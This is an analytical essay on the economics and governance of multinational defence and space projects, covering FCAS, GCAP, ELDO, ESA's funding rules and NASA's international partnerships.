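Defence economists often use the rule of thumb that *n* countries developing an aircraft together will spend about √*n* times what one country would spend alone. Four partners would therefore spend twice the cost of a national project. If the partners split the bill equally, each pays 1/√*n* of the national cost, which is 71 per cent with two partners, 58 per cent with three and 50 per cent with four. The British economist Keith Hartley has done much to spread the rule through his work on arms collaboration. It seems to have come from the experience of officials and manufacturers, since no theory explains why the exponent should be exactly one half.

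The National Audit Office's five estimates, described earlier, fit the rule well. The rule predicts 141, 173 and 200 per cent of the national cost for two, three and four partners, and every estimate is within about 12 percentage points of the prediction. But if officials used the rule, or the experience behind it, to estimate what a national version would have cost, the agreement is circular.

The rule also gives a partner with a 13 per cent share the same weight as one with 33 per cent, although a small partner may bring fewer demands and fewer duplicated factories. It ignores how the partners organise the work, yet two governments that let one firm lead should spend less than two that give rival firms a veto over each other. The Rafale, which France developed alone while four other countries developed the Eurofighter, is not necessarily a better test, because the two aircraft differ and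 so do the two sets of accounts.

Even if the rule is right, partners rarely have equal shares. Suppose a national Eurofighter would have cost 100 to develop and the joint one cost 200. With the original workshares, Britain and Germany would each have paid 66, Italy 42 and Spain 26. Britain and Germany would each have saved about a third of the cost of going alone, and Spain nearly three quarters. The partners best able to manage without the others, Britain and Germany, would therefore have gained least from staying.

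### The Future Combat Air System

In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter by about 2040, at an estimated cost of up to €100 billion. A new crewed fighter would fly with drones, connected by a secure network called the "combat cloud". According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, the companies agreed in 2019 that Dassault would lead the fighter and Airbus would lead the drones and the combat cloud.

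Spain joined as an equal partner in June 2019, which upset the balance between the companies because Airbus represented both German and Spanish industry. Julien's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article that takes Dassault's side, reports that Dassault accepted a reduction of its share to one third. Disputes between the companies went to the procurement agencies of the three countries. Because Airbus represented two of those countries, Dassault could lose a dispute to its junior partner even though it nominally led the fighter.

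Both companies could cite a principle from earlier consortia. The Eurofighter partners divided work in proportion to payment, and by that rule two countries paying two thirds of the bill should get two thirds of the work and matching influence. Dassault should have made the final decisions on the aircraft if the most experienced firm leads, as France wanted in 1985.

The governments paid for FCAS in phases. They committed about €155 million to the first research phase in 2020 and €3.2 billion to the second at the end of 2022. Together these were between 3 and 4 per cent of the estimated total cost, and no partner had promised to build the aircraft. Germany, by contrast, had already signed up for full development of the Eurofighter when it tried to leave. The companies had expected a first FCAS demonstrator to fly in 2026, but they never built one.

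### What Dassault and Airbus wanted

Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, wanted final authority over the fighter's specifications and suppliers. He argued that a project needs "a real leader" to be effective, and complained that every part of this one had several leaders. Julien reports that Trappier suspected Airbus, which had never designed a fighter by itself, of wanting to use FCAS to acquire French expertise.

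Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership. Michael Schoellhorn, the head of its defence division, told *Le Monde* that Dassault was trying to impose one-sided rules on intellectual property and "black boxes", components whose workings its partners could not see. He said this would reduce Airbus to a supplier and shut German firms out of the most valuable work. According to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, which cites the German broadcaster ZDF, Dassault refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. The two companies also disagreed about how to divide the revenue.

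Each company's account omits something that the other includes. Julien stresses that Airbus and Germany had asked for the final say on the fighter's flight controls, cockpit and stealth design, which went well beyond access to information. The head of the German air force, Ingo Gerhartz, also said publicly that each partner should be able to use the shared technology in its own later developments. But Dassault's position would have left Germany and Spain paying most of the cost of an aircraft they could not modify without asking a French company.

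Trappier objected to sharing Dassault's existing knowledge because the programme might not last. If he handed it over and the governments cancelled two years later, he asked, "how would I be protected from the competition?" The worry was reasonable, because a partner that stops paying at the end of a phase keeps what its engineers have learned. Sharing would therefore have permanently improved Airbus's options outside the programme. The governments could have reduced this risk by committing to build the aircraft, with Eurofighter-style penalties for leaving, or by limiting what a former partner could do with the technology. Without such protection, the weak commitment gave Dassault a reason to withhold its knowledge, which in turn gave Germany a reason not to commit.

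### Two air forces, two aircraft

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reports that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, questioned whether his air force would need a crewed fighter of this generation. The French navy's need for a carrier aircraft had also been an obstacle in 1985.

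In early 2026 the head of Airbus proposed building two versions of the fighter. This would have met both sets of requirements, but the partners would have lost much of the saving from a common design, and Dassault would have had a rival inside the project. Antena 3 reports that the suggestion only deepened the dispute.

In March two mediators, one French and one German, began looking for a compromise but found none. Dassault continued to insist that it could build the aircraft alone and did not want anyone to co-manage it. Merz and Macron discussed the deadlock at a western Balkans summit in Montenegro in early June. On 8 June officials in both capitals confirmed that the joint fighter project was over.

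### Who ended it?

According to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), a German official told AFP that the two leaders had reached a "shared assessment" that the companies would never agree. The French presidency also expressed regret about the companies, but Antena 3 quotes it as saying that the German authorities had decided they could put no more pressure on the firms. Julien goes further, arguing that Merz recommended the cancellation and that Germany had prepared a replacement in advance.

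His main evidence is how quickly Airbus moved. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported that by 10 June Airbus had arranged an alliance to build a new fighter. The alliance, "Team Gen 6", consists of Airbus, the European missile maker MBDA and six German firms, including the engine maker MTU and the electronics firm Hensoldt. Airbus must have planned this before the announcement, but after months of deadlock any sensible company would have had a plan ready, and Dassault had been saying openly that it could manage alone. The plan shows that Airbus expected the project to fail, but not that it caused the failure.

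German politicians have mostly blamed French industry. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a German member of the European Parliament, said French companies had claimed a dominant role and expected Germany to follow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *France, Germany end joint fighter jet development project amid reported industry dispute*. In November Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, blamed the companies on both sides and said the governments were not responsible.

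But Pistorius also said that the founders had paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. Organisation and contracts were largely the governments' job. They had let Spain join without settling who would decide when the companies disagreed, and had never agreed on what the aircraft had to do. Better-tempered managers might have kept the research going for longer, but they could not have made one design suit both a navy that needed a carrier aircraft and an air force that was unsure whether it needed a crewed aircraft.

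### What each partner has done since

In July 2026 Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped. The partners intend to continue the combat cloud and other shared systems under the FCAS name. A European source told Reuters that this was a way to save face, although the network could still be useful if it lets different national aircraft exchange data.

France is now developing its own fighter. If the square-root rule holds, development will cost France about 73 per cent more than a one-third share of the FCAS fighter would have. In return, Dassault controls the design and its technology, and the French navy gets an aircraft that can fly from its carrier.

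Germany has a harder choice, because Pistorius says its industry cannot build a fighter alone. According to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026), he expects to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035, or pursue a new European project, led by Airbus, that would deliver in the early 2040s. Sweden, where Saab makes the Gripen fighter, is the most likely partner for the Airbus project. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar* (2026) describes a report in which German officials favour a new project because the GCAP partners have already divided the work and a latecomer would do badly.

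Spain is waiting for Germany to decide. It entered FCAS through Airbus, and Libertad Digital expects it to follow Germany into whichever programme Airbus's German business joins. Germany is reportedly also talking to Spain and Sweden about a partnership between Airbus and Saab, according to Shephard Media's *Germany could secure greater influence through sixth-generation fighter partnership*. That would give Germany more control than joining GCAP would, but Airbus would again have to share the work on a fighter with a firm that has more experience of designing one.

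### The British, Italian and Japanese programme

GCAP began in late 2022, when Britain and Japan merged their fighter projects, with Italy as the third partner. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company, JAIEC, set up a joint venture, Edgewing, to run the design. None of the three companies leads the others, unlike in FCAS, where Dassault was supposed to lead.

The three governments also signed a treaty in December 2023, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published its text as *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024). A member that wants to leave must first consult the others. If it still wants to leave, it gives written notice, and its membership normally ends 12 months later. It must meet all its commitments until then, and any debts, legal claims and duties to protect secret information continue after it leaves.

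Unlike the ITER and CERN agreements, the treaty sets no minimum period of membership, so a member can give notice at any time. It also lists no penalty for leaving. The partners approve the programme phase by phase, and the treaty leaves them to define in a separate arrangement which commitments a departing member must fulfil. A member's obligations on leaving therefore depend mostly on what its government has agreed to in that arrangement and in the current phase. The partners settle disputes about the treaty by consultation, with no court or arbitrator.

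These rules did not help Italy and Japan when Britain was late with its funding. The British government had intended to publish its defence investment plan in 2025 but delayed it while ministers and generals argued about the budget. In April 2026 the partners signed a three-month contract worth £686 million to keep the engineers working. Britain published its plan on 30 June, the day that contract ran out, and promised £8.6 billion over four years. Three days later the partners gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion, according to Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*.

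The temporary contract provided about £229 million a month, compared with about £256 million under the new one, so the work did not slow dramatically in those three months. The greater damage was to trust. In *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026), the defence analyst Francis Tusa said he had heard that the Japanese prime minister had threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and go to France instead. Tusa said that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a commitment to find the money during the visit. If this is right, Japan used the threat of diplomatic embarrassment to get a funding commitment that it had no means of enforcing under the treaty. The British money may still not be secure, because the defence ministry asked for £28 billion for its plan, received £15 billion, and must also find £10.7 billion in savings.

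Britain has since proposed that Germany take part in GCAP. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, made the proposal in Berlin on 8 October, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *GCAP : Londres propose à l’Allemagne de rejoindre le programme* (2026). The German government agreed to study the idea but said it had not made a choice.

The square-root rule suggests why this appeals to a government short of money. Development with four partners instead of three would cost about 15 per cent more in total, but an equal share would fall by 13 per cent. This assumes that all four start together, but Germany would join after the others had spent years agreeing on contracts, and German firms would want work that British, Italian and Japanese firms already have. Pistorius has said that Germany must examine whether its entry would cause a long delay, which would hardly be acceptable to anyone. At the end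 of October Japan was still considering its response to Germany's interest, according to *Japan Weighs Response to German Interest in GCAP Fighter Program* (2026).

Any of the three members can stop Germany from joining, because the treaty requires unanimous consent both to open negotiations with a new member and to admit it. In November *Italy Opposes Germany's Participation in GCAP* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Italy was against German membership. Dassault had already learned from Spain's entry into FCAS how much an established partner can lose when another country joins.

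Japan, which had complained about Britain's delay, is now considering a cut of its own. At the end of November the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported that the government might reduce its contribution to GCAP to contain the cost of its next five-year defence plan (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP*). Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, has told Parliament that all three countries remain committed, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation*, but this does not rule out a smaller Japanese contribution. If Japan pays less, Britain and Italy will have to pay more, accept a slower programme or reconsider German funding.

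## From the European launcher organisation to the European Space Agency

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) spent about a decade on a rocket called Europa that never put a satellite into orbit. After that failure, European governments adopted a system for the European Space Agency (ESA) in which members are expected to change what they pay. Every three years or so, each government decides which programmes to support and how much to contribute. The GCAP treaty, by contrast, does not solve the problem Britain and Italy would face if Japan cut its contribution.

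### Britain looks for partners

In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile and looked for partners to help turn it into the first stage of a satellite launcher. It had already spent £60 million on Blue Streak, a smaller rocket for the second stage and test facilities, and did not ask for any of this back. It estimated that finishing the launcher would cost another £50 million.

Most of the experts whom governments consulted opposed building a joint European rocket. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987*, conclude that ELDO's origins were political. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was preparing to apply to join the EEC and hoped the rocket would bring Britain closer to France. In January 1961, Charles de Gaulle agreed to take part against his experts' advice, but he treated the rocket and British membership of the EEC as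 separate questions.

Britain was spending £350,000 a month to keep the Blue Streak team together, so its partners could gain by waiting. Britain first proposed dividing the costs by CERN's formula, under which it would have paid just under 25 per cent. It raised its offer to a third at a conference in Strasbourg in early 1961, because France would pay no more than about a fifth and the small countries wanted to pay less. Six invited countries then stayed out, and Britain's share rose to 38.79 per cent.

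The small countries also wanted to treat the first estimate for the whole programme, £70 million, as a ceiling, but Britain and France refused. The members agreed only to discuss what to do if the cost rose above it.

### A separate government for each stage

The members signed ELDO's convention in 1962, and it came into force in February 1964. They divided the rocket as follows.

| Country | Share of cost | Task |
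|---|---|---|
| Britain | 38.79% | First stage (Blue Streak) |
| France | 23.93% | Second stage (Coralie) |
| Germany | 22.01% | Third stage |
| Italy | 9.78% | Test satellites |
| Belgium | 2.85% | Ground guidance station |
| Netherlands | 2.64% | Radio links for flight data |

Australia, the seventh member, provided the launch site at Woomera instead of money.

Each government managed its own part and placed its own contracts. ELDO's secretariat could coordinate the work but had little control over the design or the spending. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist and one of CERN's pioneers, had warned about this in 1961. He pointed out that at CERN, engineers from all the members designed the machines together and firms competed for the contracts. He expected disputes when three stages and a satellite from four countries did not fit together.

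By December 1965 the members had raised the cost estimate from £70 million to £120 million, and they soon expected the work to take seven and a half years instead of five. Some of the increase and delay was predictable, since Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands had little or no experience of building space hardware.

Dividing the rocket by country also made the design hard to change. In January 1965 France proposed to abandon the upper stages and go straight to a more powerful rocket fuelled by hydrogen. A working group found that this would save at most 130 million of the planned 455 million units of account (a unit was worth one US dollar) and leave engineers in several countries with little to do for three to five years. Most of the group preferred to leave out the French second stage. They thought this would save about 50 million units and still produce a rocket slightly better than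 the successful American Thor Delta. The French members refused because their firms would have had nothing to build.

### Britain threatens to leave

In February 1966 Britain told its partners that it doubted whether ELDO would produce anything worthwhile. In Paris that April, the British minister Fred Mulley argued that Europa would be obsolescent by 1969 and that American rockets would be cheaper. Britain had also spent almost £100 million on ELDO and on Blue Streak, Europa's first stage, about twice as much as all the other members together. But most of that was sunk cost, and Britain had offered the earlier work on Blue Streak as a gift.

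Future spending was a better argument. ELDO had spent about £80 million, which left £40 million to spend on the December estimate, and Britain would pay about £15.5 million of that. Mulley put the cost with the more powerful rocket at £365 million. Britain's 38.79 per cent share would have been about £142 million, and most of the new money would have gone to other countries' industries.

None of Britain's partners defended the cost increases, but they wanted ELDO to continue because they did not want to depend on the United States to launch European communications satellites. Italy's minister, Rubinacci, said that stopping the first rocket would probably cost as much as finishing it. Belgium also feared that a British departure would make it harder to bring Britain into the EEC. Britain had hoped four years earlier that the rocket would help it join the EEC, and some EEC members were now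 using its wish for membership to keep it in the project.

The Dutch minister accepted that Britain's share was too high for future programmes. Rubinacci suggested that a single European space organisation should let members choose which programmes to join, and Italy circulated a draft convention based on this idea. Britain stayed after its partners cut its share, but in 1968 it refused to pay for further cost increases.

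### What the exit cost and what the structure cost

According to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, Britain and Italy left the Europa project in 1969. After several failed launches, the remaining members cancelled the first version of the rocket in 1970. France and Germany then paid 90 per cent of the cost of Europa 2, which they cancelled after its only flight, on 5 November 1971, failed.

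Britain's exit made the project much more expensive for France and Germany. Their combined share of the cost was originally 46 per cent, and it almost doubled for Europa 2. This probably made them less willing to try again after the failure of 1971.

Britain's withdrawal does not explain why the Europa rockets failed. France and Germany had replaced most of the missing money, and Europa 2 still used Britain's Blue Streak, much as Airbus kept using British wings after the British government left. Blue Streak had worked well in tests. Its first flight, in June 1964, ended six seconds early, but the next two went smoothly. The upper stages were already heavier and less powerful than planned by 1966, before Britain cut its contribution.

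Many rockets failed in the 1960s, including some under a single manager, so ELDO's failures do not prove that its structure was at fault. Ariane, which succeeded Europa, strengthens the case that it was. France managed the whole of Ariane, though other countries paid part of the cost and built parts of the rocket. Ariane used the first stage planned for ELDO's Europa 3 and reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. Britain's exit damaged ELDO's finances, but the lack of anyone in charge of the whole rocket probably did more to keep Europa from reaching orbit.

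### The package deal of 1973

European governments also had an organisation that built scientific satellites, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO). In 1971 its members agreed on a package deal that combined a science programme every member had to support with optional programmes for practical uses such as communications. The governments decided in December 1972 to merge ELDO and ESRO, and a second package deal followed in July 1973. ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency* describes the two deals as the basis of the new agency.

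In 1973, of the three largest members, France wanted a European launcher, Germany wanted to work with the United States on its space shuttle, and Britain wanted communications satellites. France therefore took the lead on Ariane, Germany on Spacelab (a laboratory that would fly inside the shuttle), and Britain on Marots (a satellite for communication with ships). Each paid the largest share of its own programme and smaller shares of the other two.

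An example with invented numbers shows why this suited all three. Suppose each programme costs 100, and its leader values it at 70 and each of the other two countries at 20. The combined value is 110, so every programme is worth building. If the countries split each bill equally, the other two must each pay about 33 for something they value at 20, and will vote against it. If the leader pays 60 and the others pay 20 each, the leader gains 10 and the others lose nothing.

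The three countries could also have agreed to build all three programmes and split the total bill equally. Each would have paid 100 for benefits worth 110. But if they later cancelled Ariane, France would have to pay 67 for two programmes it valued at 40, and would want to leave. With unequal shares, it would pay 40 for the same two programmes and could stay without losing anything. Letting members choose their shares makes the first bargain possible and also keeps the failure of one programme from breaking up the rest, which was useful when members had just watched Europa fail.

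### The rules of 1975

The governments signed the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* in May 1975, and it came into force in October 1980. Every member must support the science programme and basic activities such as technology research and studies of future projects. Members pay for these according to national income, as at CERN, and none has to pay more than 25 per cent of the total. They set the level of funding unanimously for five years at a time, and towards the end of the third year they set it for a new five-year period.

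Launchers, communications satellites and most other large projects are optional programmes. A member takes part in an optional programme unless it declares, within three months of the Council accepting the programme, that it is not interested. The participants share the cost according to national income unless they all agree otherwise. CERN's members can also decline programmes, but at ESA a government can join a programme and negotiate the size of its contribution.

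The Convention also has stronger penalties for not paying than the ITER agreement. A member loses its vote in the Council if its arrears exceed one year's contributions, although two thirds of the members can restore the vote if the cause is beyond the member's control. Two thirds can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. If the Council does not settle a dispute, any party to it can take it to binding arbitration.

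The notice rules for leaving the European Space Agency are like CERN's, except that the initial ban on withdrawal lasts six years instead of seven. A departing member still owes its share of contracts already approved and must compensate the agency for any property lost on its territory.

ESA measures geographical return, its version of *juste retour*, with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = member's share of all contracts ÷ member's share of all contributions

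A member's coefficient is its share of ESA's contracts divided by its share of the contributions, and the ideal value is 1. A member that pays 10 per cent of the contributions and receives 8 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8, the lowest that the 1975 rules accept at the reviews held every three years. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so a contract to pour concrete counts for less than one of the same value to build engines. If a member falls below the minimum, the director general has a year to correct the shortfall. After that, correcting it takes precedence over the agency's normal rules for placing contracts.

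### When a member wants to pay less

Suppose four countries plan an optional programme costing €1,000 million. A will pay 400, B 300, C 200 and D 100. Before they commit, C decides to pay only 100. The other three could cover the missing 100 in proportion to their shares, so that A pays 450, B 337.5 and D 112.5. They could also reduce the programme to 900, or start work without full funding and hope to fill the gap at a later meeting.

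Geographical return makes it easier to find another member to cover the gap. If every coefficient is 1, C's firms lose contracts worth 100 and firms in the other countries gain them. A minister in country A can therefore tell parliament that the extra 50 will go to local factories. CERN's members have no such guarantee when they cover for one another. However, money alone cannot replace a component that only C's firms can make.

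C has less freedom once the programme is under way. Under an annex to the Convention, a participant may withdraw if the cumulative overrun exceeds 20 per cent of the agreed budget. The members adjust the budget for inflation separately, so general price rises do not count towards the overrun. C has to stay and pay 240 if the cost rises to 1,200, but may leave if it rises to 1,250.

Suppose C leaves after the participants have approved contracts worth 500. C still owes 100 of that. The other three must pay the remaining 750, and A's total bill comes to 575, compared with 500 if C had stayed. The same overrun gives A, B and D the right to leave too, so one departure could lead to others. To discourage departures, the participants can agree unanimously at the start that a member that leaves must still pay its full share of the original budget. C would then owe 200 in total, and A's bill would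 be 525.

The clause allows costs to rise by more than 20 per cent before anyone may withdraw, because the participants estimate the cost again after the design phase. If the new estimate is no more than 20 per cent higher, nobody may withdraw, and later overruns seem to be measured from the new figure. The cost could therefore reach 44 per cent above the original estimate before anyone had the right to withdraw.

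The clause resembles the ceiling that Burke Trend recommended after Concorde. With a 20 per cent limit, Britain could have left ELDO by the end of 1965 without a diplomatic crisis, and the members would have had good reason to ask much earlier whether the design was working. The limit might also have ended the project sooner. ESA's participants can reconsider again at the start of each phase, which needs the approval of two thirds of them, representing two thirds of the contributions. If they cannot agree, those that want to continue can do so without the others.

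### The subscriptions of November 2025

Ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 to decide what to fund next. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the amounts promised by 27 countries, several of which are not full members. The table gives some of the results. The amounts are in the prices of different years, and some include earlier promises, so the percentages are more useful for comparison than the euro figures.

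| Programme | Budget (€ million) | Promised (€ million) | Covered | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | 79% | Germany, 30% |
| Future Earth observation missions | 1,904 | 1,800 | 95% | Germany, 31% |
| Satellite links for mobile networks | 649 | 553 | 85% | Britain, 43% |
| Moonlight (lunar communication and navigation) | 393 | 305 | 78% | Italy, 55% |
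| New engine for the Vega rocket | 262 | 161 | 61% | Italy, 87% |
| Adaptations to the Ariane 6 rocket | 304 | 146 | 48% | Germany, 61% |
| Earth observation for security, first phase | 100 | 167 | 167% | Poland, 33% |

Governments set their shares far above or below what an income formula would have given. CERN's shares, which follow national income, are a rough guide. Britain pays 15.1 per cent at CERN but promised 5.3 per cent of the money for exploration and 43 per cent for mobile networks. France pays 12.8 per cent at CERN but promised 60 per cent of the new support for operating Ariane 6 and less than 2 per cent for laser and quantum communications, where Germany and Italy together pay more than half. Under the 1975 rules, a participant's share of an optional programme should be at least a quarter of its share of the mandatory activities unless all the participants agree otherwise,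 so they must have made an exception for France.

Spain went furthest, promising the entire €325 million for ESCA+, part of ESA's Earth observation work. With only one contributor, the programme is hardly a consortium, but it lets Spain use ESA's managers and keeps a national project inside the agency.

The exploration programme had the largest gap, €797 million. To cover it in proportion to their existing pledges, participants would each have to pay 27 per cent more, or another €237 million for Germany. The first phase of the security programme received €67 million more than it needed, but ESA cannot simply move the surplus to exploration. Governments can transfer contributions between programmes, but the participants may have to approve. Poland, which promised a third of the security money, presumably wanted security satellites and contracts for its own firms.

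Some pledges were conditional. Norway had until the end of December to confirm its whole contribution, and Belgium had until the end of January 2026 to confirm parts of its own. Participants in Moonlight also decided against a proposed addition to the programme.

### The price of keeping everyone in

No member state has left ESA, whereas ELDO lost its largest contributor within about five years of its convention coming into force. ESA's record is only limited evidence of commitment, because a government that loses interest can stay in the agency and stop paying for almost everything except science. If ESA had existed in 1966, Britain could have declined to help fund the more powerful rocket without threatening to leave, but its partners would still have had to find the money.

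The flexibility is most useful for programmes that one country wants badly. A programme that many countries want a little is harder to fund, because each can promise a small amount and hope the others will promise more. In Bremen, members covered only half of a €40 million programme for preparing future communications technology, and no contributor offered more than €4 million. The subscriptions alone do not show whether members were hoping others would promise more or thought the programme was not worth €40 million.

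Geographical return probably adds to the cost of ESA's programmes, as *juste retour* does in defence. The Convention calls for competitive bidding unless it conflicts with the agency's other industrial aims, which include fair participation by all members. Without geographical return, some members would contribute less or drop out. France and Germany might get a cheaper rocket from open competition, but they would have to pay for a larger share of it.

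The rule is also easier to tighten than to relax. Under the 1975 text, the Council can raise the minimum coefficient above 0.8 at any three-yearly review, apparently by a simple majority. Lowering it below 0.8 would mean amending an annex, which requires every member's vote. Abolishing the principle would probably mean amending the Convention itself, because one of its main articles promises members a fair share of the work in return for what they pay. Every member would have to accept the change, including those whose firms would lose contracts.

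Governments that want reform could more easily start with a single optional programme. Its participants can agree unanimously to leave it out of the calculation of overall return. They could then let firms compete for its contracts on price and quality without changing the rules for the rest of the agency. Any participant could block this, but those that want open competition could try again in a new programme that excludes the participant that refused.

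## NASA's cancelled missions and the space station partnership

ESA's rules on arrears and withdrawal bind its members but not NASA, which has shared missions with ESA since the 1970s and pulled out of several. In 2026 NASA stopped work on Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit for which Europe was already building modules. But the International Space Station, which NASA runs with Europe, Japan, Canada and Russia, has been continuously crewed for more than 25 years.

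### What an American promise is worth in law

NASA usually cooperates through memoranda of understanding, in which two agencies set out what each will supply. By 2016 it had more than 750 international agreements with 125 countries, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016). Congress funds NASA one year at a time, and American law forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The memoranda therefore make NASA's work conditional on funding, so NASA can withdraw without legally breaching them if the funding stops.

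A joint mission can take ten years to build. If its funding had an independent 95 per cent chance of approval each year, the chance of approval in all ten years would be only about 60 per cent. ESA's members commit money for longer than a year at a time. In Science|Business' *ESA seeks more autonomy*, Didier Schmitt, ESA's head of future preparation, said this made ESA a more stable partner, "because we have a three-year budget, not a yearly budget".

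### The solar mission of 1981

ESA and NASA began studying a joint mission to the Sun's poles in 1974 and approved it in 1977, according to ESA. Each agency would build one spacecraft, and the two would fly over opposite poles. In 1981 NASA cancelled its spacecraft to save money.

ESA went ahead with the other spacecraft, later named Ulysses. According to NASA's *Ulysses*, the United States still supplied some of the instruments, the nuclear power source, a Space Shuttle launch and tracking. Ulysses was launched in 1990 and worked for more than 17 years, almost four times its expected life. But one spacecraft could not observe both of the Sun's poles at once. Ulysses observed the south pole between June and November 1994 and did not pass over the north polar regions until June 1995.

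The cancellation saved NASA little money. GAO's *Cost, Schedule, and Performance of NASA's Ulysses Mission to the Sun* (1988) put NASA's share at about $215 million for the original two-spacecraft plan and $207 million for the reduced one, whose cost had risen because launches were postponed. The difference understates the saving, since the delays would also have raised the cost of the original plan. According to NASA's own history of the mission, the cancellation also had the effect of "significantly eroding the confidence of international partners" in the agency's reliability.

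### The withdrawals of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 NASA told ESA that it could not afford its planned share of two observatories. LISA would detect gravitational waves with three spacecraft flying in formation, and the International X-ray Observatory would study hot gas and black holes. Both were still proposals competing for a place in ESA's programme, and construction had not begun. ESA had them redesigned as cheaper missions that it could lead. It later selected successors to both, with launches planned for the second half of the 2030s, and NASA returned as a junior partner.

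NASA had agreed to provide launches and part of the landing system for ExoMars, a European programme to look for signs of life on Mars. It withdrew in 2012, four years before the first planned launch, after budget cuts by the Obama administration. The European Space Agency turned to Russia, and the first spacecraft launched on schedule in 2016 on a Russian rocket.

*Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts* reports that ESA halted its partnership with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a few months before the rover was due to launch. ESA's members then had to find another €360 million for a European landing platform to replace the Russian one. Switching partners in 2012 had solved the immediate problem but left Europe just as dependent on hardware it could not make at short notice.

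NASA has since rejoined. Under the latest plan it will pay for the rover's launch, now due in 2028, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio, l'Europa valuta un sistema di trasporto autonomo per i suoi astronauti* (2026).

### A space station under government agreement

Europe, Japan and Canada signed an agreement with the United States in 1988 to build a space station, then called Freedom. Governments signed it as well as agencies, whereas the preliminary work had started in 1985 under agency memoranda alone. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) explains that a commitment by governments over many years had become essential because each partner now expected to spend billions of dollars.

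The agreement allowed the station's design to change. NASA shrank the station several times to fit its budget, and under the memoranda it could decide when the partners failed to agree. The partners were entitled to percentages of the station's power and crew time, so a smaller station gave them less of both without any amendment to the agreement.

The largest change came in 1993. President Clinton ordered a cheaper design, and in June the House of Representatives kept the station by a single vote, the same week it voted to stop the Super Collider. In the autumn the United States and Russia agreed to merge their station programmes. The other partners formally joined in inviting Russia that December, but by then the two countries had settled the main points. Russia took over much of the propulsion and the first living quarters. The planned orbit was changed to one that Russian rockets could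 reach, although the Shuttle could carry less to it.

Europe, Japan and Canada had good reason to complain about how Russia joined the space station partnership, but its entry may have saved their investment. Russia brought hardware and decades of experience, and its participation gave the White House a foreign-policy argument for the station. In 1994 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 155 to keep the station.

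### The terms of 1998

Fifteen governments signed a new space station agreement in January 1998. Its text, published in Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), makes each partner's financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds" and commits the partners only to their best efforts to obtain the money. Europe had moved from memoranda to an agreement between governments, but Congress was as free as before to refuse to pay.

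Governments were slow to ratify the space station agreement. The first modules went into orbit in 1998, but the agreement came into force for the United States and Russia only in March 2001 and for European governments in June 2005, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The database lists no British ratification.

The accompanying memoranda divide the use of the station. Europe keeps 51 per cent of the research space in its laboratory, Columbus. NASA gets 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent in return for supplying the power, cooling, transport and robotics on which Columbus depends. Japan has the same arrangement for its laboratory, Kibo. Russia keeps the use of its segment, and the other partners divide the remaining power and crew time.

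| Partner | Share of power and crew time outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% |
| Japan | 12.8% |
| Europe | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% |

The partners share the common operating costs in the same proportions, but under the agreement they must barter rather than exchange money where they can. Europe covered much of its share with five cargo ships, launched between 2008 and 2014, and then began building the service module for Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon. It also built two of the station's connecting modules in exchange for the Shuttle launch of Columbus.

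### An easy exit that nobody has used

A partner can leave the space station partnership by giving one year's written notice. Unlike ITER's, the withdrawal article, reproduced in JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal*, sets no minimum period of membership. The partners must try to agree on the terms of a departure before it takes effect. If one European state leaves, the European partner as a whole keeps all its rights and obligations.

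Canada faces a stricter withdrawal rule because it supplies the station's robotic arm. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the arm. In general, though, the treaty does little to discourage withdrawal. No partner has left, not even Russia after 2022.

The space station's hardware does more than the treaty to keep the partners together. Europe's Columbus laboratory has no engines and draws its power and cooling from the rest of the station, so Europe could not take it away or run it alone. The American and Russian segments also depend on each other. Once the modules were joined in orbit, a partner could leave only by abandoning a laboratory it had already paid for.

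Under barter, as with other in-kind contributions, withdrawal hurts both sides. If Europe had left while it was supplying cargo ships instead of cash, it would have closed a production line at home and NASA would have had to find another vehicle. But one partner usually delivers first and bears the risk that the other won't deliver, as Gateway's partners did.

### Gateway and Mars Sample Return

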